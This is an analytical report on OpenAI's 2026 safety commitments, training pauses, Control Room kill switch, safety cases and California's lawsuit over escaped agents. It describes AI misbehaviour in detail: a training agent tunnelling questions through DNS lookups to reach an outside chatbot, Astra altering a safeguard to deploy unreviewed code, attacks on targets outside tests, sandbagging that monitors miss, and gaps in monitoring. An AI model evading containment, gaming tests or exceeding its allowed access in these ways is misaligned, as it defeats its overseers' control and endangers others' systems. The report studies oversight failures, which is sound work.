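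If those targets are met, a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first warning sign. But when there is doubt, the run is stopped, which is a stricter default than the one OpenAI applied to the Critical threshold. The monitoring became compulsory for all RL training and tests with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, and from 7 August for every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model on the work being monitored. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", but the estimate covers only that work and varies considerably between tasks.

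OpenAI relies first on Astra being less inclined to misbehave, and treats monitoring as a second layer. After the Hugging Face attack, it tested this by planting decoys outside the assigned target in the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Sol went after the decoys in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's serious cases included altering a safeguard so that it could deploy unreviewed code.

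### Whether OpenAI halted development

OpenAI narrowed Astra's development but did not halt it. Work that met the stricter controls continued after 7 August. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra continued while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. OpenAI restarted the large RL run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

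A sensible halt would still allow some work on Astra, because OpenAI needed to keep testing the model to find out whether it had reached the threshold, and needed to train it to make it safer. The company gave safety and alignment work priority when it moved projects into the new environments. It is harder to justify the company's largest planned frontier RL run as work of this kind.

OpenAI's best defence is that it followed the rule that applied at the time. Until 1 September it had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. For a model that OpenAI forecasts will reach the threshold, the framework requires "additional safeguards" during development but not a halt, and OpenAI added safeguards on 7 August.

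That defence fits the wording of the commitment, but it means that OpenAI, which would have to carry out the halt, also decides when the evidence is strong enough to start it. Development can continue until then. OpenAI's post of 1 September both called Astra Critical and judged its safeguards adequate, so the public record contains no day on which OpenAI considered the model Critical and its safeguards inadequate. A developer that always waits until its safeguards are ready before calling a model Critical would never have to halt.

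OpenAI had treated uncertainty more strictly with ChatGPT agent in 2025, when it applied the High classification as a precaution. The same approach to Astra would have started the halt on 6 August. But the High classification had required only safeguards that OpenAI had already prepared, whereas a halt would have stopped work on its next flagship model.

### Whether a Critical standard existed

The other possible defence is that the halt was already over. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified a standard, and the company could say that the controls it listed on 7 August were that standard. On that reading, it could have designated Astra Critical the same day and continued work that met the controls.

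OpenAI has not described the controls in those terms. It called them stricter security controls for "higher-capability models". On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident, and by 28 August it had new requirements that it considered good enough for the large run. These may have amounted to a Critical standard for development, but OpenAI has not published them in a form that outsiders could compare with the framework.

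OpenAI came closest to setting a public standard on 1 September, under the heading "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". It wrote that safeguards must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model. It set no measurable threshold for meeting these goals. For example, it published a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, but not the rate required for a Critical model.

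The framework's test for release offers little help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the April 2025 text only required safeguards at the High level to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and that this would sound necessary and sufficient at any level of danger. Astra supports the objection, because OpenAI used the framework's phrase for High models when it approved Astra, its first Critical model, for release.

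OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it did not. On 18 August, after the first finding on Astra, it was still promising to "evolve" the document, and its system card of 3 September uses the 2025 definitions. This is not a breach, because the framework stated only an expectation. But the missing update is the main reason nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the condition for ending the halt had been met.

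### The reports and the people who decided

OpenAI did better on its release documents. The system card contains detailed results for each category of dangerous capability. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement. The card also includes what OpenAI calls a public summary of its internal Safeguards Report, without details that might help attackers. The framework permits such omissions, so the company met this commitment on the day of the release.

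According to the system card, the Safeguards Report informed a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The framework prescribes this sequence. OpenAI does not name the person who made the decision or disclose whether the advisers attached conditions or disagreed among themselves.

Much less is known about the decisions that the halt clause governs. In its posts, OpenAI attributes the 6 August finding and the 28 August restart only to "we". The 7 August announcement does not mention the framework's fast track for urgent risks, in which the chair of the advisers coordinates an immediate response with the leadership. The posts do not mention the board's Safety and Security Committee, which may have reviewed the restart, although the framework does not require it to.

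OpenAI also did not invoke its exit clause in any of these posts. It justified the release by the strength of its own safeguards, not by a competitor's actions. Its claim is therefore easier to challenge, because it depends only on the evidence about Astra.

OpenAI followed the required procedure for the release and published evidence for its decision, although outsiders cannot verify that the safeguards were sufficient. It applied the weaker rule on additional safeguards to development, which it never halted. This avoids a clear breach only because the framework lets OpenAI decide when a model has reached the Critical threshold.

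### What outside testers found

The system card also includes results from outside testers that complicate OpenAI's case for the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking tests in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra could not reach real systems. When the instructions did not mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

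Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automatic replies. It also often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real systems. The institute was still testing this possibility when OpenAI released the model.

On 28 September, The Next Web reported, the institute published a less favourable comparison. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol. OpenAI had called Astra its "most aligned model to date". The result is compatible with that description, because completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, and Astra is more skilled than Sol. But the risk to people whose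 systems it might attack depends on how often it completes attacks, whether through skill or willingness.

Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its account of the tests to add that observing no failures does not establish that a model will behave well elsewhere, and that the decoy test involved only two planted services. Apollo Research, which tested Astra over three days, recorded much less deception than in Sol, but Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

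OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because its chain of thought reveals less. In the UK institute's tests, Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning 93 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for Sol. It could also solve much harder mathematics problems without writing any reasoning. The institute did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor.

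OpenAI tested its monitoring by instructing Astra to carry out sabotage secretly in simulated company systems. A monitor built for the test, which could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions, caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI actually uses sometimes gave an attempt too low a priority to page the security team, and that page is the alert that leads to a pause. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

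Deliberate underperformance on tests, known as sandbagging, is a more direct problem for the framework because capability reports depend on test results. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag and avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of the cases on one set of questions and none on another. OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this secretly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens findings that a model is below a threshold, such as the one on AI self-improvement, but not the Critical designation, since a model cannot fake a working attack by underperforming.

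OpenAI responded with another commitment, writing that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model behaves well in unfamiliar situations. It did not publish the limit.

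## OpenAI's second training pause and the withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September 2026, 17 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, an OpenAI agent got around the restrictions on its training environment and asked a chatbot on the public internet questions. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. That autumn it also withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and introduced safety cases for its research.

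### How the agent reached the internet

The agent's task, which did not involve hacking, was to identify the author of a blog post from extracts and a few biographical clues. According to Clubic's *Après un nouvel incident, OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles*, the agent found nothing useful with OpenAI's search tool, so it tried several search engines from the command line, also without success. OpenAI sent all web requests from the environment to an offline store of saved pages, except for those to the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses.

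A DNS lookup can carry a message because it goes to the server in charge of the name, which can read text hidden in the name and put an answer in its reply. The agent found that the internal system returned an address for a well-known name and rejected an invented one, a sign that lookups were reaching outside servers. It then put questions in domain names and used a public service to pass them to a chatbot. After testing the channel by asking for the capital of France, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen contained clues about the blogger, and four were about ways to search the web or find a similar channel.

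In its reasoning, the agent wrote that the user had authorised only searching and that public DNS services were acceptable. OpenAI counts any evasion of its restrictions as misalignment, whether or not the task involved testing the network. That seems right, because someone could use the same channel to send a stolen password instead of questions about a blogger.

OpenAI had several protections in place that day:

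| Protection | What happened on 20 September |
|---|---|
| Offline web store | Blocked web pages but not DNS lookups |
| Detector for abnormal DNS traffic | Ignored this environment because of how staff had configured it |
| Misalignment monitor | Raised a top-priority alert within 15 minutes of the first outside answer |
| Human reviewer | Acknowledged the alert three minutes later |
| Automatic stop | Never triggered |
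| Manual stop | Ended the run two and a half hours after the alert |

OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes and, unless the alarm proved false, to pause within another 30. It detected the escape in half the target time but took five times as long as planned to stop the agent.

When staff reviewed the logs, they found other outside DNS contacts whose severity ratings were too low. Some of those lookups had returned only a fixed notice that a service had closed. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks and limited lookups to a short list of approved domains.

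### Eleven days without frontier training

Besides training, OpenAI suspended all use of its most capable models with tools, including evaluations, and at first set no date for resuming. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause therefore seems to have covered OpenAI's own research but not the products its customers were using.

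Press accounts differ on the date and the cause. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on 2 September, but Clubic's date of 20 September fits the length of the pause better. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the pause to one model's use of a configuration error. TechCrunch links it to a series of incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). There were certainly other incidents. On 25 September, for example, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had sent 53 images from ChatGPT users to outside hosting services. If the pause began on the day of the DNS escape, the escape was probably the immediate trigger, though the other incidents may have affected how long the pause lasted.

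Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown security flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. Brotli's source code had included a fix for the error since February, before anyone knew it was a security hole, but no new version had been released, so attackers could still have used the flaw to run their own code on affected systems.

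OpenAI fixed the problems it had found and cut frontier training off from the internet. It concluded that it had found no route agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This rules out an escape that is both easy and hidden, but not one that is difficult or that staff would see. An escape that staff can see is tolerable only if someone stops it promptly, which did not happen on 20 September.

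OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems from a pilot review earlier in the year. They had not verified the repairs. This information came out too late for anyone outside OpenAI to use it to argue against the restart.

The *Preparedness Framework* gives stronger grounds for considering this pause obligatory than it did for the two-week pause that summer. OpenAI had called Astra Critical on 1 September, and its "most capable models" presumably included at least one at that level. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards for such a model even during development. After the automatic stop failed, it was hard to argue that the safeguards met this standard, and the natural reading is that development could not continue until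 they did. On that reading, OpenAI kept a written commitment. But it later cited the pause as one of the costly choices it makes without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards, which makes the pause sound more voluntary than required.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to the systems and actions that its task allowed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

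OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra even though it sometimes attacked targets outside the test in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations. If GPT-6.1 Astra behaved no worse, OpenAI had raised its standard within a month, but if it behaved much worse, the old standard would have been enough to block its release. OpenAI said in its November post that it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, which fits a higher standard, but only the failure rates could show which explanation is right.

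OpenAI attributes the decision only to "we", so the public does not know who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it.

The framework's capability thresholds don't cover the fault, because they describe what a model can do, not whether it keeps to its task. The rule that a High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment might still have applied. GPT-6.1 Astra was almost certainly at least High, since it was an upgrade of a Critical model, and a model skilled at hacking is more dangerous if it doesn't keep to its assigned targets.

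The framework required the leadership to withhold the model if they considered that risk too great. If they thought the risk was acceptable but wanted a better-behaved product, withholding it was voluntary. "Our safety standards" could mean either, so it is unclear whether OpenAI was keeping a commitment.

The decision also leaves open how OpenAI may use the base model, the pretrained model that a developer trains further to follow instructions and use tools. If the fault arose in that later training, OpenAI could return to the same base model and try again. It could also keep the unreleased version for its own research, where a tendency to exceed its scope would still be dangerous. OpenAI's actual use of the base model is also not publicly known.

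### What OpenAI wants shown before training

At the end of September, shortly before training resumed, OpenAI published guidelines for making reinforcement learning safer. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of measures: alignment training, containment and monitoring.

The alignment measures are meant to stop a model from learning that cheating is rewarded. Agents and staff check the training tasks for loopholes, and developers adjust the graders, the programs that assign rewards, to penalise attempts to exploit the test. The graders should not see the model's chain of thought, because a model that loses reward for writing down a plan to cheat may learn to cheat without writing it down, which leaves monitors with less evidence. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels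 at which this blocks the work.

To test containment, OpenAI recommends having partly trained versions of the frontier model attack the sandbox, once staff have analysed whether that is safe. The attacks should cover every service the model can reach during training, including the offline web store. Such a test might have found the DNS exception before the agent did.

The monitoring system should run live and miss as few misaligned actions as possible. A priority alert should page someone on call and automatically pause the run. OpenAI recommends keeping agents' transcripts in write-once storage for later investigations, so that nobody can alter the evidence. Such records matter because staff discovered the earlier DNS contacts only by going back through the September logs.

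These practices are sensible but do not yet amount to a safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify the practices. It believes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because new complexity emerges at each new level of capability. It limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning, so they do not cover internal or external deployment.

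### Control Room

About six weeks later, OpenAI began requiring an approved safety case for much of its research. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced on 9 November, that tracks jobs across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case.

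When a researcher starts a job, its code requests an identifier from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks whether the job still has permission. To end the job, a researcher or a monitoring system withdraws that permission through Control Room. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* explains that the rest of the job's code may keep running but receives no more output from the model.

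OpenAI put the check in the engines because they are fewer and more uniform than the research code, which is decentralised and changes constantly. If each experiment had to include its own stop function, the function could be missing or broken in some of them.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. There is a delay because the system briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests, so a job that has lost its permission can keep using the stored copy until it expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

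If Control Room breaks down or comes under attack, the engines refuse every request until it recovers. In September, by contrast, the agent kept running after a safeguard failed. The Insider reports that the new rule applied only to frontier research at launch, with other research to follow within days, and that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system.

The 35 seconds begin only after a person or monitoring system decides to intervene. On 20 September, a reviewer acknowledged the alert within about 18 minutes of the first outside answer. If the reviewer had immediately ordered a stop through Control Room, the agent would have received its last output within about 19 minutes of that answer. But OpenAI's staff took two and a half hours to act, and a faster way to stop the agent would not have shortened the time they spent deciding. The improvement will be largest if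 the monitoring system can order the stop itself, which Control Room allows.

Automatic stops can also interrupt legitimate work. If a laboratory ran 50,000 jobs a week and the monitor wrongly stopped one in 1,000, researchers would lose 50 jobs a week and would soon ask for a less sensitive monitor. CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no independent test results and no figures on false alerts or on how often it has used Control Room.

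### Reviews at each stage and the promised framework

OpenAI's post of 18 November divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before it can move to the next stage. During research, when OpenAI is least sure of a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. Alignment matters more as the model gains wider access, so a model that strays from its task might be acceptable in a sealed environment but not in public. This may explain why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

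Without one of these reviews, a model stays where it is, but it is less clear who conducts them. OpenAI's decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The word "may" means that a model could move from research to daily use by staff without either body considering it.

OpenAI continues to test its containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. This is probably the best available test of whether the containment holds against such models, but it depends on the models trying their hardest, and OpenAI has admitted that it probably could not reliably detect models that secretly underperform. If an agent found a way out and did not report it, the containment would look secure.

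The April 2025 framework contains none of these new procedures. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* and other August reports said OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but it remains unclear whether the new version has appeared. Until the framework includes the procedures, OpenAI can relax them without amending its main safety policy. A rule that every agentic job needs a safety case may be strict in practice but still easier to abandon than the older, vaguer promise to halt at Critical.

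On 30 November, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, proposed thresholds for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before their models crossed each threshold. Altman and Brockman cited the competitive disadvantage from the September pause as a reason for common standards.

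They suggested defining the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among eight equally likely continuations, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument than the word "Critical". But InfoCom, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing the threshold, and OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests.

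The first threshold would depend on whether developers can still monitor their models. OpenAI had already promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond an unpublished limit, and a shared threshold could let outsiders check that limit. The proposal includes no way to enforce the threshold.

### How the new documents compare with safety cases elsewhere

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other industries have used them for decades. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name but left out much of the method. Developers who cite other industries' record as a reason to use safety cases need to use the techniques behind that record.

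Their main complaint is that work on AI safety cases has concentrated on the decision to deploy a finished model. In this work, researchers tend to conclude that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, such as simulated bird strikes, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development. A proper safety case begins with development and lasts until the system is retired. Its writers identify the hazards, assess and control each one, and set an acceptable level of risk. Otherwise it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely endorses a decision already made.

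OpenAI's rule is in one respect better than the practice Feakins and colleagues criticise, because it requires a safety case before a research job runs. But the September guidelines apply only from reinforcement learning onwards, when the model's basic design is already fixed. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for separate stages of training, since a decision at one stage can create a danger at another. One of their examples is a model design that improves performance but makes the chain of thought harder to read. They think managers should consider this risk before development starts, and it is relevant to Astra, whose reasoning was less revealing than its predecessor's.

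In other industries, an independent party usually reviews the developer's safety case. At OpenAI, the researchers who want to run a job presumably write its case or adapt an existing one, and neither Raj nor The Insider identifies who approves it. A laboratory with many similar jobs could satisfy the rule with a standard form. Control Room, which decides whether to release a model's output, can check that an approved case exists but cannot judge whether its argument is sound. In about six weeks, OpenAI went from calling safety cases an aspiration to requiring one for every agentic research job. That speed makes it a real possibility that the cases will be paperwork that does little to make the jobs safer.

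A useful safety case must also be able to fail. Suppose OpenAI had written one for the September run, claiming that the agent could not reach the internet because all its web requests went to an offline store. The statement about web requests would have been true, but the conclusion would have been false, because the DNS exception gave the agent another way out. A reviewer who asked for a list of every way data could leave the environment would have had a good chance of finding it. Feakins and colleagues find a similar gap between evidence and conclusion in a published sketch of a safety case, which claims that a system poses no risk of new cyberattacks and offers evidence, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

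The case would probably have relied on monitoring as a second line of defence. If one run in 1,000 led to an escape, and the monitor and automatic stop missed one escape in 100, only one run in 100,000 would lead to an unstopped escape. This holds only if the protections fail independently. If half of all escapes came from mistakes that also disabled the stop, the rate would be about one in 2,000, or 50 times higher. OpenAI's configuration in September had this kind of weakness, because its DNS detector excluded the same environment that had the DNS exception.

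A stricter case would state in advance what would invalidate it, such as any unauthorised outside contact or any automatic stop that failed to trigger. If one of these happened, OpenAI would withdraw permission from every job that relied on the same claim until someone had fixed the argument. Control Room makes this technically possible because it can stop any job whose identifier it has.

Some AI researchers doubt that safety cases are worth the effort. Feakins and colleagues cite one critic, Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases worsen developers' reasoning and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

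OpenAI's own reservation about complexity is a better objection. An engineer can explain from the design why an aircraft part will bear a load, but nobody can predict from a training plan exactly how a frontier model will behave. AI developers will therefore have to rely more on tests of behaviour than aviation does. But complexity does not excuse the failures of the sandbox, the DNS settings and the automatic stop on 20 September, because those are ordinary engineered systems.

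## Legal duties to follow a published policy: GPT-5.3-Codex and California's lawsuit

Since 1 January 2026, California can penalise large AI developers for not following the safety policies they write for themselves, under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The first public allegation of a breach came within six weeks.

### What SB 53 requires

The main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company may change its framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons,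 within 30 days.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the steps it took under the framework. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 22 days after the release, which would probably have been too late. Google could have argued that the release was not a deployment, because the Act excludes access that a developer gives mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but that would have been hard to argue when the model was open to every free user.

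The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about how well the company follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an essay for The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these policies.

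Under SB 53, a company has to withhold a model only if its own framework requires it to, so the legal force of a withholding commitment depends on how the company worded it.

### The European code and New York's Act

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a rule against release. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies with the EU's binding AI Act. Under the code, a signatory goes ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. It sends a Model Report on each of its most capable models to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally before the model goes on the European market. In the report, it must justify its decision to proceed. The signatory chooses its own criteria for acceptable risk but has to defend them to the AI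 Office.

New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed the RAISE Act, which banned deploying a frontier model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to model it more closely on California's law, and the amendments removed the ban before the Act could take effect.

| | California, SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
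|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Document for a new model | Public transparency report | Model Report to the AI Office | Public transparency report |
| Rule against release | Only what the developer's framework contains | No going ahead unless the developer finds the risks acceptable | Only what the developer's framework contains |
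| Enforcement | Attorney General | European Commission | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum would be $600 million.

New York's ban would have let a court judge a release without relying on the developer's own policy. Developers could fairly object that they could not tell in advance whether a release was lawful, because nobody yet knows what counts as a reasonable risk from a frontier model. But courts apply standards of reasonableness to other new products. Without the ban, New York developers comply as fully by following a weak framework as by following a strong one.

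### The release of GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the three tests behind that decision: solving professional-level hacking puzzles, finding and exploiting real flaws in web applications, and carrying out multi-step attacks on a simulated network. A model has to pass all three to be High, but passing does not prove that it is High, because the simulated network has no active defenders and the puzzles test only isolated skills.

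GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. It scored 90 per cent on the web applications. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, scored 87 per cent, but OpenAI had judged it not consistent enough. OpenAI could not rule out that the new model had reached the High level, so it applied safeguards as a precaution.

The dispute is about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. The framework requires safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases any model rated High. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides what it can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had deployed GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards.

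OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", but the measures it described were designed to disrupt "threat actors", meaning human attackers. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledges on page 29 that its measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI argued that the misalignment safeguards are necessary only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It told Nolan that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in the system card. OpenAI said its tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

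This reading has some support, because the framework's table on long-range autonomy also mentions misalignment safeguards. It makes practical sense too, since a model that soon loses track of a task is less likely to carry out a long, hidden attack on its developer. But the cybersecurity rule contains no condition about autonomy. The autonomy table already refers to models that are High in any category, so if the cybersecurity rule also depended on autonomy, OpenAI would have had little reason to write it separately. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

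OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It treated the model as High in hacking capability because it could not rule that out. Yet it concluded that the model lacked long-range autonomy, while admitting that it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This is weak evidence, because the most autonomous model in existence could still be well below the level OpenAI had in mind. But if OpenAI had applied the same precaution to autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards.

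The allegation also has a gap. The rule applies to large-scale internal deployment, so a public release alone would not break it. OpenAI's engineers probably did use a leading coding model widely, but neither Nolan nor Gallagher gives evidence of how widely.

The Midas Project's reading is the better one. If OpenAI's staff used the model at scale without the misalignment safeguards, the company broke this part of its framework. It could have avoided the problem by amending the framework before the launch, since SB 53 would have required it only to publish the new text and its reasons. The clarification in the system card came out with the model, so it gave nobody advance notice.

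No ruling, finding or penalty over the release has become public, and the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the same safeguard in place. The attack involved different models, but it was an example of the danger that the rule addresses.

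### California's suit over the escaped agents

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* calls it the first state lawsuit over cyberattacks by AI agents. No court has ruled on the state's allegations.

Bonta makes two legal claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that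 the danger unsafe tests pose to companies, public bodies and people online outweighs their benefits.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with their public safeguards removed, and that in the weeks before the attack the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that agents read non-public data on Australian government websites in June and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

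Some of this will be hard for OpenAI to dispute, because it has acknowledged that it was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. To prove the claim about misleading statements, the state must also show that OpenAI had led people to believe otherwise. The state relies on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments.

#### The 80 incidents

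In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint alleges more specifically that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been as brief as an agent contacting a server it was not supposed to reach.

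Outsiders cannot tell how serious most of the incidents were. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. The state alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office.

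#### Whether the case is about the safety policy

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. In the introduction, Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but he does not mention SB 53, or name or quote the *Preparedness Framework*. Press accounts of the two claims do not mention SB 53 either. A breach of SB 53 could in principle still support the state's case, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

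The state has practical reasons to rely on the older laws. Under SB 53, it would have to show that OpenAI had broken a particular provision of its own policy, and the Codex dispute shows how easily a company can contest what its wording means. A nuisance claim depends on what the agents did to other people, whatever OpenAI had promised.

#### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

The state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per defendant for each violation. The named defendants are OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its operating company.

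The total penalty would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once against both defendants, together they would owe $400,000. If it counted each of a million users whom OpenAI had misled, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. A court order could matter more than either sum, because it could stop OpenAI from running certain tests until the company had better containment. No one outside the company has that power under the *Preparedness Framework*.

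Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI labs had found. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions or goals.

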